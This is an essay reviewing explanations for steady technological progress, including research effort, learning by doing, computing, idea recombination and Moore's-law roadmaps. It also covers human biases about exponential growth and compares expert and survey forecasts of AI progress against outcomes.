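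The correlation between successive yearly cost changes also helps show whether costs return to trend after a shock. If they returned fully each year, an unusually bad year would usually be followed by an unusually good one, and the correlation would be −0.5. In a simple random walk, it would be zero. Farmer and Lafond obtained usable estimates for 45 of the improving technologies, and 35 showed a positive correlation. This is weak evidence that shocks build on one another, because averaging costs over each year can produce positive correlations by itself. But the result is hard to reconcile with costs returning quickly to trend.

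Slow catching up is much harder to rule out. Suppose costs closed 10% of the gap to their trend each year, so that half of a shock disappeared in about six and a half years. The correlation between successive changes would be only −0.05. An estimate of that correlation from 20 yearly changes would typically be off by about 0.2, so the estimate could easily be positive. Many of Farmer and Lafond's series have only 15 or 20 data points, and they say that most are much too short for standard statistical tests of a random walk to work.

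Another limit is that the test counts against a steady shared driver only if that driver sets the level of cost, not the pace at which cost falls. If the driver were the number of engineers at work, for example, a year of lost progress might stay lost, because the engineers would continue at their usual speed from where they were.

A driver that sets the level of costs but itself wanders would also go unnoticed, because each technology's cost would follow it away from any straight line and look like a random walk. With such a driver, the costs of different technologies would return to a stable relation with one another, even though none returned to its own trend. Testing for this would require long records that cover the same years, which the existing cost data mostly lack.

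### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the tests and the results we would expect under each explanation. Human bias here means a tendency to expect progress to be less steady than it is, so we can check for it only by testing human forecasters.

| Test | Common latent factor | Common form | Selection and measurement | Human bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do many technologies have steady slopes? | Yes, if the factor is steady | Yes | Yes, among the ones people study | No prediction |
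| Do technologies move together, apart from the effects of inflation adjustments and energy prices? | Yes, if the factor varies | Only if they affect one another | Only if they share sources or methods | No prediction |
| Do they still move together after researchers allow for links between them? | Yes, if the factor varies | No | Only if they share sources or methods | No prediction |
| Do costs return to their trend after a shock? | Yes, if a steady factor sets the level; no, if it sets the pace | No, if independent steps accumulate | Only where the shock was a recording error | No prediction |
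| Is progress steadier where there are more independent advances? | Not necessarily | Yes | Not necessarily | No prediction |
| Are technologies chosen at random as steady as the famous ones? | Yes, if the factor affects them similarly | Yes, if they improve through similar processes | No, they are less steady | No prediction |
| Do people expect less steady progress than actually occurs? | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Yes |

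## Candidates for the shared driver

So far the common latent factor has been only a term in an equation. To explain steady progress in many fields, a real driver would have to affect all of them and change steadily, yet allow milk and DNA sequencing to improve at very different rates. There are at least five candidates: research effort, production, cheaper computing, ideas borrowed from other fields, and shared expectations about how fast technologies should improve.

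### Research effort

Research tends to get harder as a field advances, but the number of people doing it also tends to grow. If the two roughly balance, progress is steady. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for this pattern in a range of industries, products and firms. They treated growth as the product of two terms:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

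The transistor density of chips kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. By this measure, the average chip researcher became about 94% less productive.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes more of their findings in *Is Science Slowing Down?* on Slate Star Codex. Research on crops grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the measure, while soybean yields kept rising by about 1% a year. Across the US economy, researchers became about 25 times less productive over ninety years. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this and other evidence, and also finds that each improvement has taken more and more effort in varied fields.

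Transistors and researchers both grew exponentially, but Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, defended comparing the percentage growth in transistors with the number of researchers, because discoveries have percentage effects. A new material that allows 5% more transistors on a chip does so whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. If each researcher made such discoveries at a constant rate, a constant number of researchers would be enough for exponential growth.

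Since it wasn't enough, later discoveries must have taken more work. A simple equation for this is

growth rate = c × researchers / performance^β

where c is a constant and β measures how quickly the problems get harder. For chips, an 18-fold rise in researchers over about 45 years, during which density doubled about 22 times, implies a β of roughly 0.19. Each doubling then raises the number of researchers needed to keep up the pace by about 14%. If the number had stayed at its early-1970s level, the equation gives only ten or eleven doublings, and by the end density would have been doubling every eight years instead of every two.

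The equation also shows how research effort could make progress steady. A field that gets ahead of its trend slows down because its remaining problems are harder, while one that falls behind speeds up because it has easier problems left. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, performance ends up growing at n/β. Fields with different values of β can therefore improve at different rates even if their research effort grows at the same rate.

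But the correction is slow. At the rate implied by the figures for chips, a field closes only about 6% of any gap each year, so half of a setback would remain after 11 years. Most existing cost series are too short to distinguish such a slow correction from none.

### Whether steady growth is the default

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander argues that constant progress from exponentially growing effort should be the null hypothesis, the result to expect unless there is evidence against it. The US economy grew by about 2% a year in 1930, and there are now 25 times as many researchers. If progress rose in proportion to effort, he reasons, the economy would now grow by about 50% a year, and someone earning $30,000 in 2000 would have earned about $50 million by 2018. Similarly, if ten founders of psychology produced ten insights worth a page in a textbook, today's hundred thousand experimental psychologists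 should produce a hundred thousand in a generation. He also notes that the world had two local marathons in 1900 and now has over 800, but marathon records haven't fallen any faster.

These examples are good evidence that results don't rise in proportion to effort, but much weaker evidence that the growth rate should stay the same. With 25 times as many researchers, economic growth could have halved to 1% or doubled to 4%, and neither would have been as absurd as 50%. Alexander acknowledges that his argument "isn't an explanation". Calling the pattern the default restates it without explaining why effort and difficulty should offset each other so closely.

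He thinks discoveries get harder because people make the easy ones first. In the 1670s one man discovered phosphorus in his own urine. Discovering element 117 took an isotope from Tennessee, a reactor and an accelerator in Russia, and an international team of theorists. This explains the rising difficulty but not the rising effort.

The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* gives a reason for the second part. Suppose an economy invests 10% of its output in growth each year, and each unit invested returns 1.3 units. Output then grows by 3% a year, and so does the amount available to invest. A society that spends a constant share of its income on research will therefore spend exponentially more as it gets richer. The supply of researchers is harder to keep growing, because it eventually depends on population, whose growth has slowed. Alexander suggests that AI systems that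 can do research could remove this limit.

The growth in research effort may, however, be partly a result of progress. Better chips sell well, and the sales pay for more chip researchers. So the figures from Bloom and colleagues can't show how much progress would have slowed without the extra people.

Comparisons between fields also give little evidence that a field's own effort determines how fast it improves. Basnet and Magee cite earlier work that found no correlation between a field's rate of improvement and the number of patents it produces. According to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, exponential improvement continues even where the number of patents doesn't grow exponentially. Patents are an imperfect measure of effort, though they tend to rise and fall with research spending.

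Worldwide research effort is a better candidate for a shared driver, because discoveries in one field can help others. This explanation would be hard to defend if worldwide effort stopped growing and most technologies still kept their old rates for several decades. A few years would not be enough to tell, because in the equation above, a field with the β of chips would take about 16 years for its rate of improvement to halve.

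### Production

Costs may also fall because people get better at making things. Wright studied aircraft of a fixed design in the 1930s. He thought that workers became faster with practice, and that factories wasted less material and acquired better tools. Economists call this learning by doing.

The effect of production on cost is hard to measure because lower prices also increase sales. If a product gets cheaper for some other reason, it will sell more, and the extra production will appear to have caused the fall in cost. Production also tends to grow steadily over time, which is why Moore's and Wright's laws so often fit the same data.

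*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) examines US military production in the Second World War to get around both problems. The government ordered aircraft, ships and weapons because of the war, not because they had become cheaper. According to a summary from INET Oxford, production also rose and then fell, so experience and time did not increase together as they usually do.

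The table shows why this helps, using an invented aircraft whose production rises and falls over three years. In the experience column, cost falls by 20% each time the total number produced doubles. In the time column, cost falls at a constant rate to the same final value.

| Half-year | Planes made | Total so far | Cost if only experience matters | Cost if only time matters | Cost if both matter equally |
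|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 69 |
| 3 | 100 | 150 | 42 | 65 | 52 |
| 4 | 100 | 250 | 35 | 52 | 43 |
| 5 | 40 | 290 | 34 | 42 | 38 |
| 6 | 10 | 300 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

In the last year, cost falls by 35% if only time matters, but by 6% if only experience matters, because the factory is adding few planes to a large total. Real data are much noisier, but with enough products the difference should be clear.

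The real products fell roughly halfway between the two extremes, according to the published version of the study, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022). The result supports policies that create demand for a technology to make it cheaper.

The half of the fall that followed time instead of experience still needs explaining. Research, new materials and better machine tools could all have contributed. The war might also have affected the split, because factories with more orders than they could fill had strong reasons to change their methods and reduce absenteeism. That could make experience look more powerful than it would be in peacetime.

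Commercial production can't be necessary for progress either. Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee's *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (2015) examines 13 technologies whose cost or performance improved significantly before anyone was selling them. It attributes the gains to deliberate research that led to new materials, new processes and smaller features. Practice may also have played a part, since laboratories learn by making prototypes.

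Production has a more basic problem as a shared driver, because experience is mostly specific to the product. Making bombers doesn't teach anyone to make plastics. If both get steadily cheaper through practice, they have a common form of improvement rather than a shared driver, unless something else, such as general economic growth, raises demand for both.

If learning by doing sets the pace, Wright's law implies that progress should slow in industries that stop growing. If costs in many such industries kept falling at the same yearly rate as before, production could not be setting the pace. Given the wartime evidence, though, production probably has some effect.

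### Cheaper computing

Almost every field now uses computers to design products, run simulations or control machinery. Computing has been getting cheaper at a fairly regular rate for decades, which could cause the fields that use it to improve at regular rates too.

Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked for this effect in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power accounted for between 49% and 94% of the improvement in performance. In all five, they found that computing power had to grow exponentially for performance to improve in a straight line:

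performance = a + b × log(computing power)

Each doubling of computing power raises performance by the same amount, b × log 2. If computing power doubles every two years, performance rises by that amount every two years.

Whether this is steady improvement in percentage terms depends on the measure. In the usual chess rating system, a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 50 points every year improves its odds by 33% every year. But if the measure is, for example, how many days ahead a weather forecast is useful, a constant yearly gain is a shrinking percentage.

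Computing's share of the improvement is probably easier to overstate than to understate. Computing power and performance both rose for decades, and any two series that do this will be strongly correlated. Programmers also found better methods during those years. Some of those methods only became practical because computers were faster, so it isn't obvious how much of the improvement to attribute to each.

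A larger problem is that steady progress is much older than the computer. Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, found that the accuracy of mechanical clocks roughly doubled every thirty years between 1400 and 1920, a gain of about 100,000-fold on the fitted trend. The efficiency of steam engines rose by a factor of about 2.5 every thirty years from 1742 to 1850. For most of the chemicals in Farmer and Lafond's data, the records of falling costs also end by the early 1970s, when few factories relied on computers.

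Cheaper computing might still explain why several fields have improved steadily in recent decades, but it does not explain why steady improvement is so common in general, or why computing itself has improved steadily.

A change in chip design offers a way to test computing's more recent role. In the early 2000s the speed of individual processors levelled off because faster chips produced too much heat. Manufacturers began to put several processors on each chip, which helps only if a program can split its work between them. If computing drives progress in other fields, those that depend on programs that can't do this should have slowed down, while the rest should have continued much as before. If both groups kept the same pace, computing probably matters less than the correlations suggest.

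### Borrowed knowledge

Inventors often solve a problem with an idea from another field. For example, light stays inside a dense material if it meets the surface at a shallow enough angle, and engineers have used this effect in fibre-optic communication, microscopy and fingerprinting. To work out how to control their aeroplane, the Wright brothers compared flying to riding a bicycle, which the rider has to balance actively, and studied how birds adjust their wing tips to roll.

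The model of Basnet and Magee starts with a pool of practical ideas open to every field. In each time step, each idea gets on average one chance to combine with another. If a quarter of these attempts succeed, the pool grows by one-eighth:

ideas in the next step = ideas now × (1 + 0.25/2)

The pool grows by 12.5% in every step, however large it becomes. But the number of basic ideas, those that use a natural effect for the first time, limits the number of useful combinations. With n basic ideas there are 2^n − 1 possible combinations, so five allow 31 and twenty allow more than a million.

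New basic ideas come from science, which needs instruments that come out of the pool. When Basnet and Magee started a simulation with five basic ideas and let science supply new ones slowly, the pool stalled repeatedly and grew by only about 4% to 6% a step on average. When there were plenty of basic ideas, or science supplied new ones quickly, the pool grew smoothly at close to the full rate. They compare the stalling to the centuries of halting progress before the industrial revolution.

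### Why fields would improve at different speeds

All technologies in the model use the same pool but benefit from it to different degrees:

improvement rate = K × A / d

K is the growth rate of the pool. A measures how strongly performance responds to a change in the design, and d is the number of components each change affects.

Computer chips have a high A. If engineers halve the width of a chip's features, signals switch about twice as fast and four times as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip can do about eight times as many calculations per second in a given volume. Combustion engines improve with size, but their power per unit of volume rises at most roughly in proportion to their dimensions. Chips therefore have an A about three times that of engines. They actually improve about seven times as fast, so differences in d would have to account for the remaining factor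 of about 2.3.

Basnet and Magee suggest that d might range from 1 to about 6. Combined with a three- or four-fold range in A, this would allow the fastest technologies to improve 18 to 24 times as fast as the slowest. The measured ratio is about 22. The agreement is encouraging, but A is known for too few technologies for this to be a test, and Basnet and Magee say at least ten would be needed.

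They also argue that the model explains Farmer and Lafond's finding that faster technologies are noisier. If the growth of the pool varies from year to year, a high A and a low d amplify the variation along with the average. But the variation would come from the shared pool, so all technologies would have their good and bad years together, and nobody has shown that they do. The variation should also fade as the pool grows. The pool's growth would typically vary from one step to the next by 77% of the average with ten ideas in the pool, but by only about 2% with ten thousand. That is far too little to match the data, so most of the noise must come from somewhere else.

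The model's exponential growth also depends on growing effort. Every idea can be combined with others in every step, so the number of attempts rises as fast as the pool of ideas. If inventors could make only five attempts a year, a pool of ten ideas would still grow by 12.5% in the first year, but after 80 years it would hold about 110 ideas and grow by only 1.1% a year. Basnet and Magee call the assumption of growing effort critical, and support it with the roughly exponential growth in patents, research spending and engineering graduates. Borrowed knowledge is therefore more an explanation of how research effort produces new ideas than an alternative to effort as the driver.

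### What patents show about borrowing

If borrowing matters, fields that are well connected to the rest of technology might improve faster. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* builds on a measure of how often a patent lies on the chains of citations that link other patents. The measure compares each patent against randomly rearranged versions of the citation network, which makes patents of different ages and fields comparable. A field's score is the average of its patents' results, on a scale from 0 to 1.

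Across the 30 technologies with measured rates, this average had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate, so it accounts for about 64% of its variance. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* uses an equation in which a field that scores 0.1 higher has an estimated rate 1.86 times as high. A simpler measure, the average number of citations a field's patents receive in their first three years, had a correlation of 0.76 with the improvement rate in an earlier study of 28 fields.

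A central position might speed up a field by giving it more ideas to borrow. But a field that improves quickly is also more useful to others, so their inventors will cite it more often and make it more central. The correlations can't separate these two effects. The earlier work that found no link with the number of patents also found no link between how fast a field improved and how much outside knowledge it used, though every field used a great deal. It compared invention to a rising sea that lifts all technologies, by amounts that depend on the nature of each one.

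Of the five candidates, the pool of ideas is closest to a common latent factor in the strict sense, because K appears in every technology's rate. If K fell by a tenth, the improvement rate of transistors would fall from 0.50 to 0.45 and that of milk from 0.020 to 0.018. A long slowdown that affected only some technologies would therefore be evidence against the model, as would an industry that kept improving at its old rate for decades after secrecy or an embargo cut it off from ideas elsewhere. The small shared component in the productivity trends of US sectors suggests that K, if it exists, hasn't changed much since 1950.

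### Expectations within a working lifetime

Lienhard had a different explanation for the steady progress of clocks and steam engines. He proposed that engineers and their customers get used to a certain rate of improvement in each device. Over a working generation of about thirty years, they neither demand nor accept a larger percentage gain than they are used to, so each generation multiplies the device's performance by the same factor.

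The table gives some of the factors he found, along with the equivalent yearly rates.

| Technology | Measure | Period | Gain in 30 years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land transport | Speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86-fold | 2.1% |
| Mechanical clocks | Accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95-fold | 2.3% |
| Steam power | Fuel efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5-fold | 3.1% |
| Air transport | Speed | 1884–1967 | 10-fold | 8% |
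| Liquid-fuelled rockets | Height reached | 1926–1957 | 807-fold | 25% |

Technologies that began before the 1830s improved at similar, slow rates, and later ones improved faster from the start. Lienhard concluded that a technology's rate of improvement is fixed early in its life and never changes. Land transport kept improving at its old rate even after aircraft had overtaken it.

His rules for choosing data make this conclusion less surprising. He treated a technology as complete once it approached a physical limit, and as replaced if a new development changed its character. These rules are reasonable, but they exclude many cases where a rate might have changed. For example, the great acceleration in computing around the Second World War doesn't appear as a rate change because his record of computers begins in 1945.

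The clock data also fit the overall trend better than they fit the proposed cause, which is that each generation insists on its usual improvement. In 1758 the best clock in Lienhard's table ran for almost ten days before it was off by a second. In 1850 the clock at Greenwich Observatory ran for about seven. If the proposed cause were right, three generations of clockmakers should have improved accuracy almost eightfold, but it didn't improve at all. It then rose about sixfold by 1877.

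Lienhard also estimated how quickly the improvement rates of new technologies were rising, but his formula has failed badly since. It implies that a technology born in 2000 should improve about 15-fold every year, but DNA sequencing, the fastest in Farmer and Lafond's data, became only about 2.3 times cheaper each year. The theory also doesn't explain why people would come to expect a doubling from clocks and an 807-fold gain from rockets, because it takes each factor from the trend it is supposed to explain.

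### Moore's law as a target

Expectations have a clearer role in the chip industry. Carver Mead, the Caltech professor who popularised the phrase "Moore's law", told Courtland in *Q&A* that the law is about how humans are. He said a great many people have to put in creative effort, which they won't do unless they expect it to succeed, so their belief "is what causes the thing to happen".

Mead also acknowledged that physics had to allow it. In the late 1960s he and a student calculated that transistors would still work at 150 nanometres, about a hundredth of the smallest size people had thought possible. Engineers could then keep shrinking silicon transistors for decades without entirely new materials. Belief alone wouldn't have produced the same progress in an industry with less room to improve.

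IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, by the historian Cyrus Mody, explains how a shared target could set the pace. Making a chip takes many steps that depend on one another, and different companies supply the machines and materials for each. These companies have to begin work long before the chips go into production, often without knowing exactly what the others are doing. The industry's International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors turned Moore's law into targets for almost every part of the process.

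Such a target discourages companies from moving too slowly or too quickly. A supplier whose machine is late may lose its customers, and, as VipulNaik suggested, one that gets ahead of the plan gains little. Each company keeps to the schedule because it expects the others to.

Roadmaps could explain why transistor costs have been less volatile than expected for their fast rate of improvement. But the costs of memory chips, which come from the same industry, have been about as volatile as expected for their rate, perhaps because memory prices swing with supply and demand. Roadmaps also can't explain steady progress in general. Beer, sodium and refined sugar were among the easiest products to forecast in the study by Nagy and colleagues, and none is known for an industry-wide schedule.

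### Beliefs that cause steadiness and beliefs that misread it

Engineers who expect transistor density to double in two years can order equipment, hire staff and plan factories so that it does. An investor who looks at a chart and thinks progress was smoother than it was may make bad decisions, but that mistake doesn't change the numbers on the chart. Density might keep rising much as before if all the investors forgot Moore's law, but equipment makers would find it much harder to coordinate if they all forgot it.

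The records could show whether an industry was pursuing a real target or onlookers merely held a mistaken belief. An industry that falls behind a real target has a reason to spend more and catch up, so faster progress should tend to follow a bad year. A mistaken belief among onlookers would have no such effect. Researchers could compare each edition of the roadmap with later results to check whether manufacturers made up for missed targets or simply moved them.

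If Moore's forecast was driving the industry rather than following it, changes to the forecast should come before changes in the industry's pace. Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components would double every year for a decade. In 1975, with more data, he changed the period to two years. According to IEEE Spectrum, people have continually reformulated Moore's law to keep it accurate. Revising the law to fit what has already happened makes it look more reliable, but doesn't make the progress it describes any steadier.

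## Human biases about the pace of progress

People can expect progress to be smoother or more uneven than it is. They can also misjudge its speed. Each error affects forecasts differently. Suppose there are 100 technologies whose costs vary independently, and four people each give a 95% range for the future cost of every one.

| Forecaster's mistake | Outcomes inside the ranges | Where the misses fall |
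|---|---|---|
| None | About 95 | Both sides |
| Expects half the real variation | About 67 | Both sides |
| Expects twice the real variation | Nearly all | Almost no misses |
| Expects the right variation but progress that is too slow, by one standard deviation of the outcome | About 83 | Nearly all on the side of faster progress |

For fifty years, psychologists have studied how people misjudge speed. They have done much less work on whether people misjudge smoothness, and most of that work was not about technology.

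### Patterns in noisy series

People tend to expect random sequences to alternate more than they do. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky (1985), in *The Hot Hand in Basketball*, showed basketball fans sequences of hits and misses. One sequence switched between hits and misses half the time, as expected by chance, yet 62% of the fans said it showed streaks. The sequences they thought most random switched 70% or 80% of the time.

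Someone with this intuition would expect a good year for solar prices to follow a bad one. If good and bad years alternated 70% of the time, the noise that builds up over several decades would be about a third smaller than with independent years, so costs would stay closer to their trend. In reality, good and bad years for costs tend, if anything, to come in streaks. This intuition could therefore make people expect too smooth a future and see turning points where a chart shows only noise.

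Other experiments suggest that people do notice how uneven a series is. In *Effects of Data Noise on Statistical Judgement*, Harvey, Ewart and West (1997) asked people to forecast several future points of a noisy series. The most accurate forecasts would lie on a smooth line, but people scattered theirs around it, more so when the past data were noisier. They may have wanted their forecasts to look realistic, but they didn't expect a noisy series to become smooth.

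### Hindsight

Knowing an outcome makes it seem more likely than it did beforehand. Fischhoff (1975) showed this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, using an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had been told that the British won gave it 57%.

The same effect probably distorts histories of technology. Once a design has succeeded, earlier designs look like steps towards it, and histories leave out rivals that seemed just as promising at the time. This makes progress seem more orderly than it did to the people working on it, and could make readers too confident about the next step.

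Hindsight also makes people misremember what they expected. The people who joelbkr says came to trust straight-line extrapolation had made only implicit guesses, and people whose guesses were more accurate than the lines would have had less reason to change their minds. Forecasts recorded at the time are much better evidence.

### Lone inventors and simultaneous invention

Greenblatt suspected that people expect progress to be more uneven than it is. Popular histories could encourage this by crediting each invention to one inventor and one moment of insight. Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day as Alexander Graham Bell in 1876, but a history that credits only Bell would make the telephone's timing seem to depend on the accidents of his life.

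*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. A reply to Slate Star Codex on the blog Acquisition Talk describes such discoveries as almost inevitable because networks of researchers have enough overlap and competition to be reliable.

Each inventor matters less when others are working on the same problem. Suppose four teams are trying to solve a problem, and each would take 20 years on average, with the same chance of success every year. The first solution would arrive after five years on average. Without one of the teams, it would take 6.7 years, a delay of only 20 months. If only one team were working on the problem, losing it would mean no solution.

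We can't tell from the list how common this overlap is, because Ogburn and Thomas collected only cases with more than one inventor. Some of the paired inventions also differed in important details. A better study would start with a random sample of inventions and count how many had more than one independent inventor. If an average of two teams would eventually reach each idea independently, about 69% of the ideas found would have more than one finder. With an average of half a team per idea, the figure would be 23%.

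Even if simultaneous invention is widespread, progress could still come in jumps. Ten teams might all be waiting for the same instrument and then succeed together once it appears. The record of simultaneous invention is good evidence that progress doesn't depend on a few irreplaceable people, but weaker evidence against jumps. The idea that stories of lone inventors make people forecast jumps is also still a guess.

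### Underestimating exponential growth

There is much stronger evidence that people underestimate the speed of exponential growth. According to Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiment on this in 1975. Participants saw the start of a growing series and had to continue it by intuition. When the series grew by a factor of e^b at each step, their answers grew by roughly

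e^(βb)

A correct answer has a β of 1. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) report in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* that β was typically below 0.2.

For example, the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 grows about 2.7-fold at each step and reaches about 22,000 five steps later. Someone with a β of 0.2 would expect about 400. The title of the 1978 paper indicates that seeing more of the series doesn't improve people's estimates.

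Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people misjudged series considerably less when they fell than when they rose, whether shown as numbers or graphs. About a quarter of those who saw numbers answered correctly. The difference between falling and rising series matters for technology because the same progress can be presented as a falling cost or as rising performance.

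Levy and Tasoff measured the bias in a representative sample of Americans. Participants answered ten questions about the value of investments and earned money for accuracy. They did this online, so they could use a calculator or ask a friend. Levy and Tasoff fitted each person's answers with a formula that treats part of the growth as compound and the rest as simple. At a constant growth rate r over T years, someone who starts with 1 expects

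(1 + a × r)^T + T × (1 − a) × r

Here a measures how accurately a person accounts for compounding, where 1 means they compound correctly and 0 means they ignore it. About a third of the sample had an a of 0, the median was 0.6, and 96% were below 1. A graph intended to correct the bias had no effect.

If a technology improved by 40% a year for ten years, its performance would rise 29-fold. Someone who underestimated compounding by the median amount would expect a 10-fold rise, and someone who ignored compounding would expect a 5-fold rise.

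The formula also implies that people overestimate how far a falling quantity will fall, and Levy and Tasoff's data support this. If a cost falls by 10% a year, it drops to 35% of its starting value in ten years, but someone who ignores compounding would expect it to reach zero. The same person would expect performance per dollar to rise 2.1-fold when it actually rises 2.9-fold. So this bias can make progress seem faster than it is when presented as falling cost, and slower when presented as rising performance per dollar.

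Other evidence comes from household borrowing. In *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, Stango and Zinman used a 1983 US survey that asked people how much they would repay in total if they bought $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate this implied. Because the buyer owes less each month, a total of $1,200 implies a rate of about 35%, though it may look like 20%. Fewer than 1% of respondents gave a rate that matched their own total, and over 99% of the wrong answers were too low. When the true rate was 50%, the typical answer was about 30 percentage points too low.

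Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, attribute such errors to a tendency to treat exponential growth as linear, and find that more biased households borrow more and save less. But the furniture question does not isolate this tendency well. Levy and Tasoff point out that answering it took several steps of arithmetic, that respondents were not rewarded for accuracy, and that the answers were sensitive to what people thought interest rates usually were.

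The size of the error also depends on how the growth is described. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people to estimate the spread of a disease. When cases grew by 26% a day, 90% of people told the growth rate showed the bias, compared with 67% of people told that cases doubled every three days. The median estimate was 15,000 cases in the first group and 256,000 in the second, while the correct answer was about a million. When cases grew by 9% a day, 65% of people told the growth rate showed the bias, compared with 41% of those told the doubling time.

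Logarithmic charts may also help people forecast exponential growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 people each made forecasts from 20 charts of an epidemic. They strongly underestimated growth on linear scales but were more accurate on logarithmic ones.

### Damped trends

People also misjudge trends that aren't exponential. They usually forecast values that are too low when a series is rising and too high when it is falling, which psychologists call trend damping. One possible explanation is that people start from the latest value and don't adjust it enough.

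Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend damping*, found evidence against insufficient adjustment as the explanation. When a series had a shallow slope, people made the opposite error and forecast too much change, which insufficient adjustment can't produce. The pattern also appeared when people forecast only one series, so it didn't depend on comparing series within the experiment. Harvey and Reimers suggest people have adapted to the trends they usually meet and assume a new one will be similar.

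If so, people would underestimate the progress of a technology that improves exceptionally fast, such as DNA sequencing, and overestimate the progress of one that improves very slowly, such as milk production. They would misjudge the speed even if they judged the size of the yearly fluctuations perfectly.

### What a bias in observers can explain

A bias can explain why a trend surprises people or why they trust it too much, but it can't explain why forecasts of the trend succeed. Farmer and Lafond's model uses only past costs, so if it forecasts well, the reason must lie in the costs themselves or in how researchers selected them. People's expectations would affect the model's accuracy only if people acted on them, as chip companies do with Moore's law.

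The reply on Acquisition Talk compares straight lines of progress to hindsight bias, because people choose what to measure after seeing what succeeded. We would define progress in computing differently if nobody had invented the transistor. Similarly, the arrival of stealth aircraft would appear as an enormous leap on a chart of stealth but wouldn't stand out on a chart of aircraft speed.

This is a good objection to trends that people identify in hindsight. Suppose there are 20 measures of a technology, and each is equally likely to rise or fall in any decade. About five will rise in two successive decades. A historian who picks those five at the end could say that their first-decade trends predicted the second decade. But an analyst who picked the ten measures that rose in the first decade, before seeing the second, would then see about five of them fall.

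The objection is therefore much weaker when people set both the measure and the forecast in advance, because choosing an AI test can't by itself determine what models will score on it next year. A biased choice can still make the results unrepresentative. For example, AI researchers like to track tests on which models have started to improve but still have plenty of room left, so those tests may show unusually fast progress.

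### Contests between people and trend lines

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' past forecasts for six energy technologies, and forecasts from trend models (versions of Moore's and Wright's laws), with actual costs in 2019. The trend models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer to it.

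However, the experts and the trend models both underestimated progress in almost every technology. A human bias can't explain the models' errors, so some of the experts' pessimism may also reflect an acceleration that wasn't visible in earlier data. The experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 than the models did. They may have expected progress to be smoother than it is, but people often give ranges that are too narrow on other subjects too.

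More recently, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts about AI against 18 months of progress. Many came from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Todd also made forecasts.

| Group | Todd's verdict | Example |
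|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Too slow, among the worst | Expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026; they reached $100 billion by July |
| General public | Too slow, among the worst | Average forecast for the coding test LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026 was well below Todd's 23%; AI reached 53% a year early |
| AI experts | Too slow, but better | In a survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054; it did so in 2026 |
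| AI company leaders | Slightly too fast | Events they predicted within six months took six to 18 |
| Todd | Better than most, but too slow | Expected 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026; AI reached 94% by September |

Todd's verdict on company leaders is generous, since an event that takes 18 months instead of the predicted six takes three times as long. The panel also did better on some questions. For example, most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far.

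Todd compared forecasts with outcomes, not with a particular trend line. The results also don't mean that superforecasters are generally poor at this kind of work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that, in a 2022 tournament covering AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, they were about as accurate overall as experts in those subjects. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that within nine months, both groups on the panel raised their expectations of AI's impact.

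People who followed AI closely were much better at predicting how AI would score on tests of ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through an AI newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
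|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

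Survey respondents overestimated progress in software repairs and public concern, but underestimated revenue by almost half. Exponential growth bias doesn't explain the revenue error well, because a one-year forecast involves little compounding. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The survey also gave them an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct one would still have given only $19 billion.

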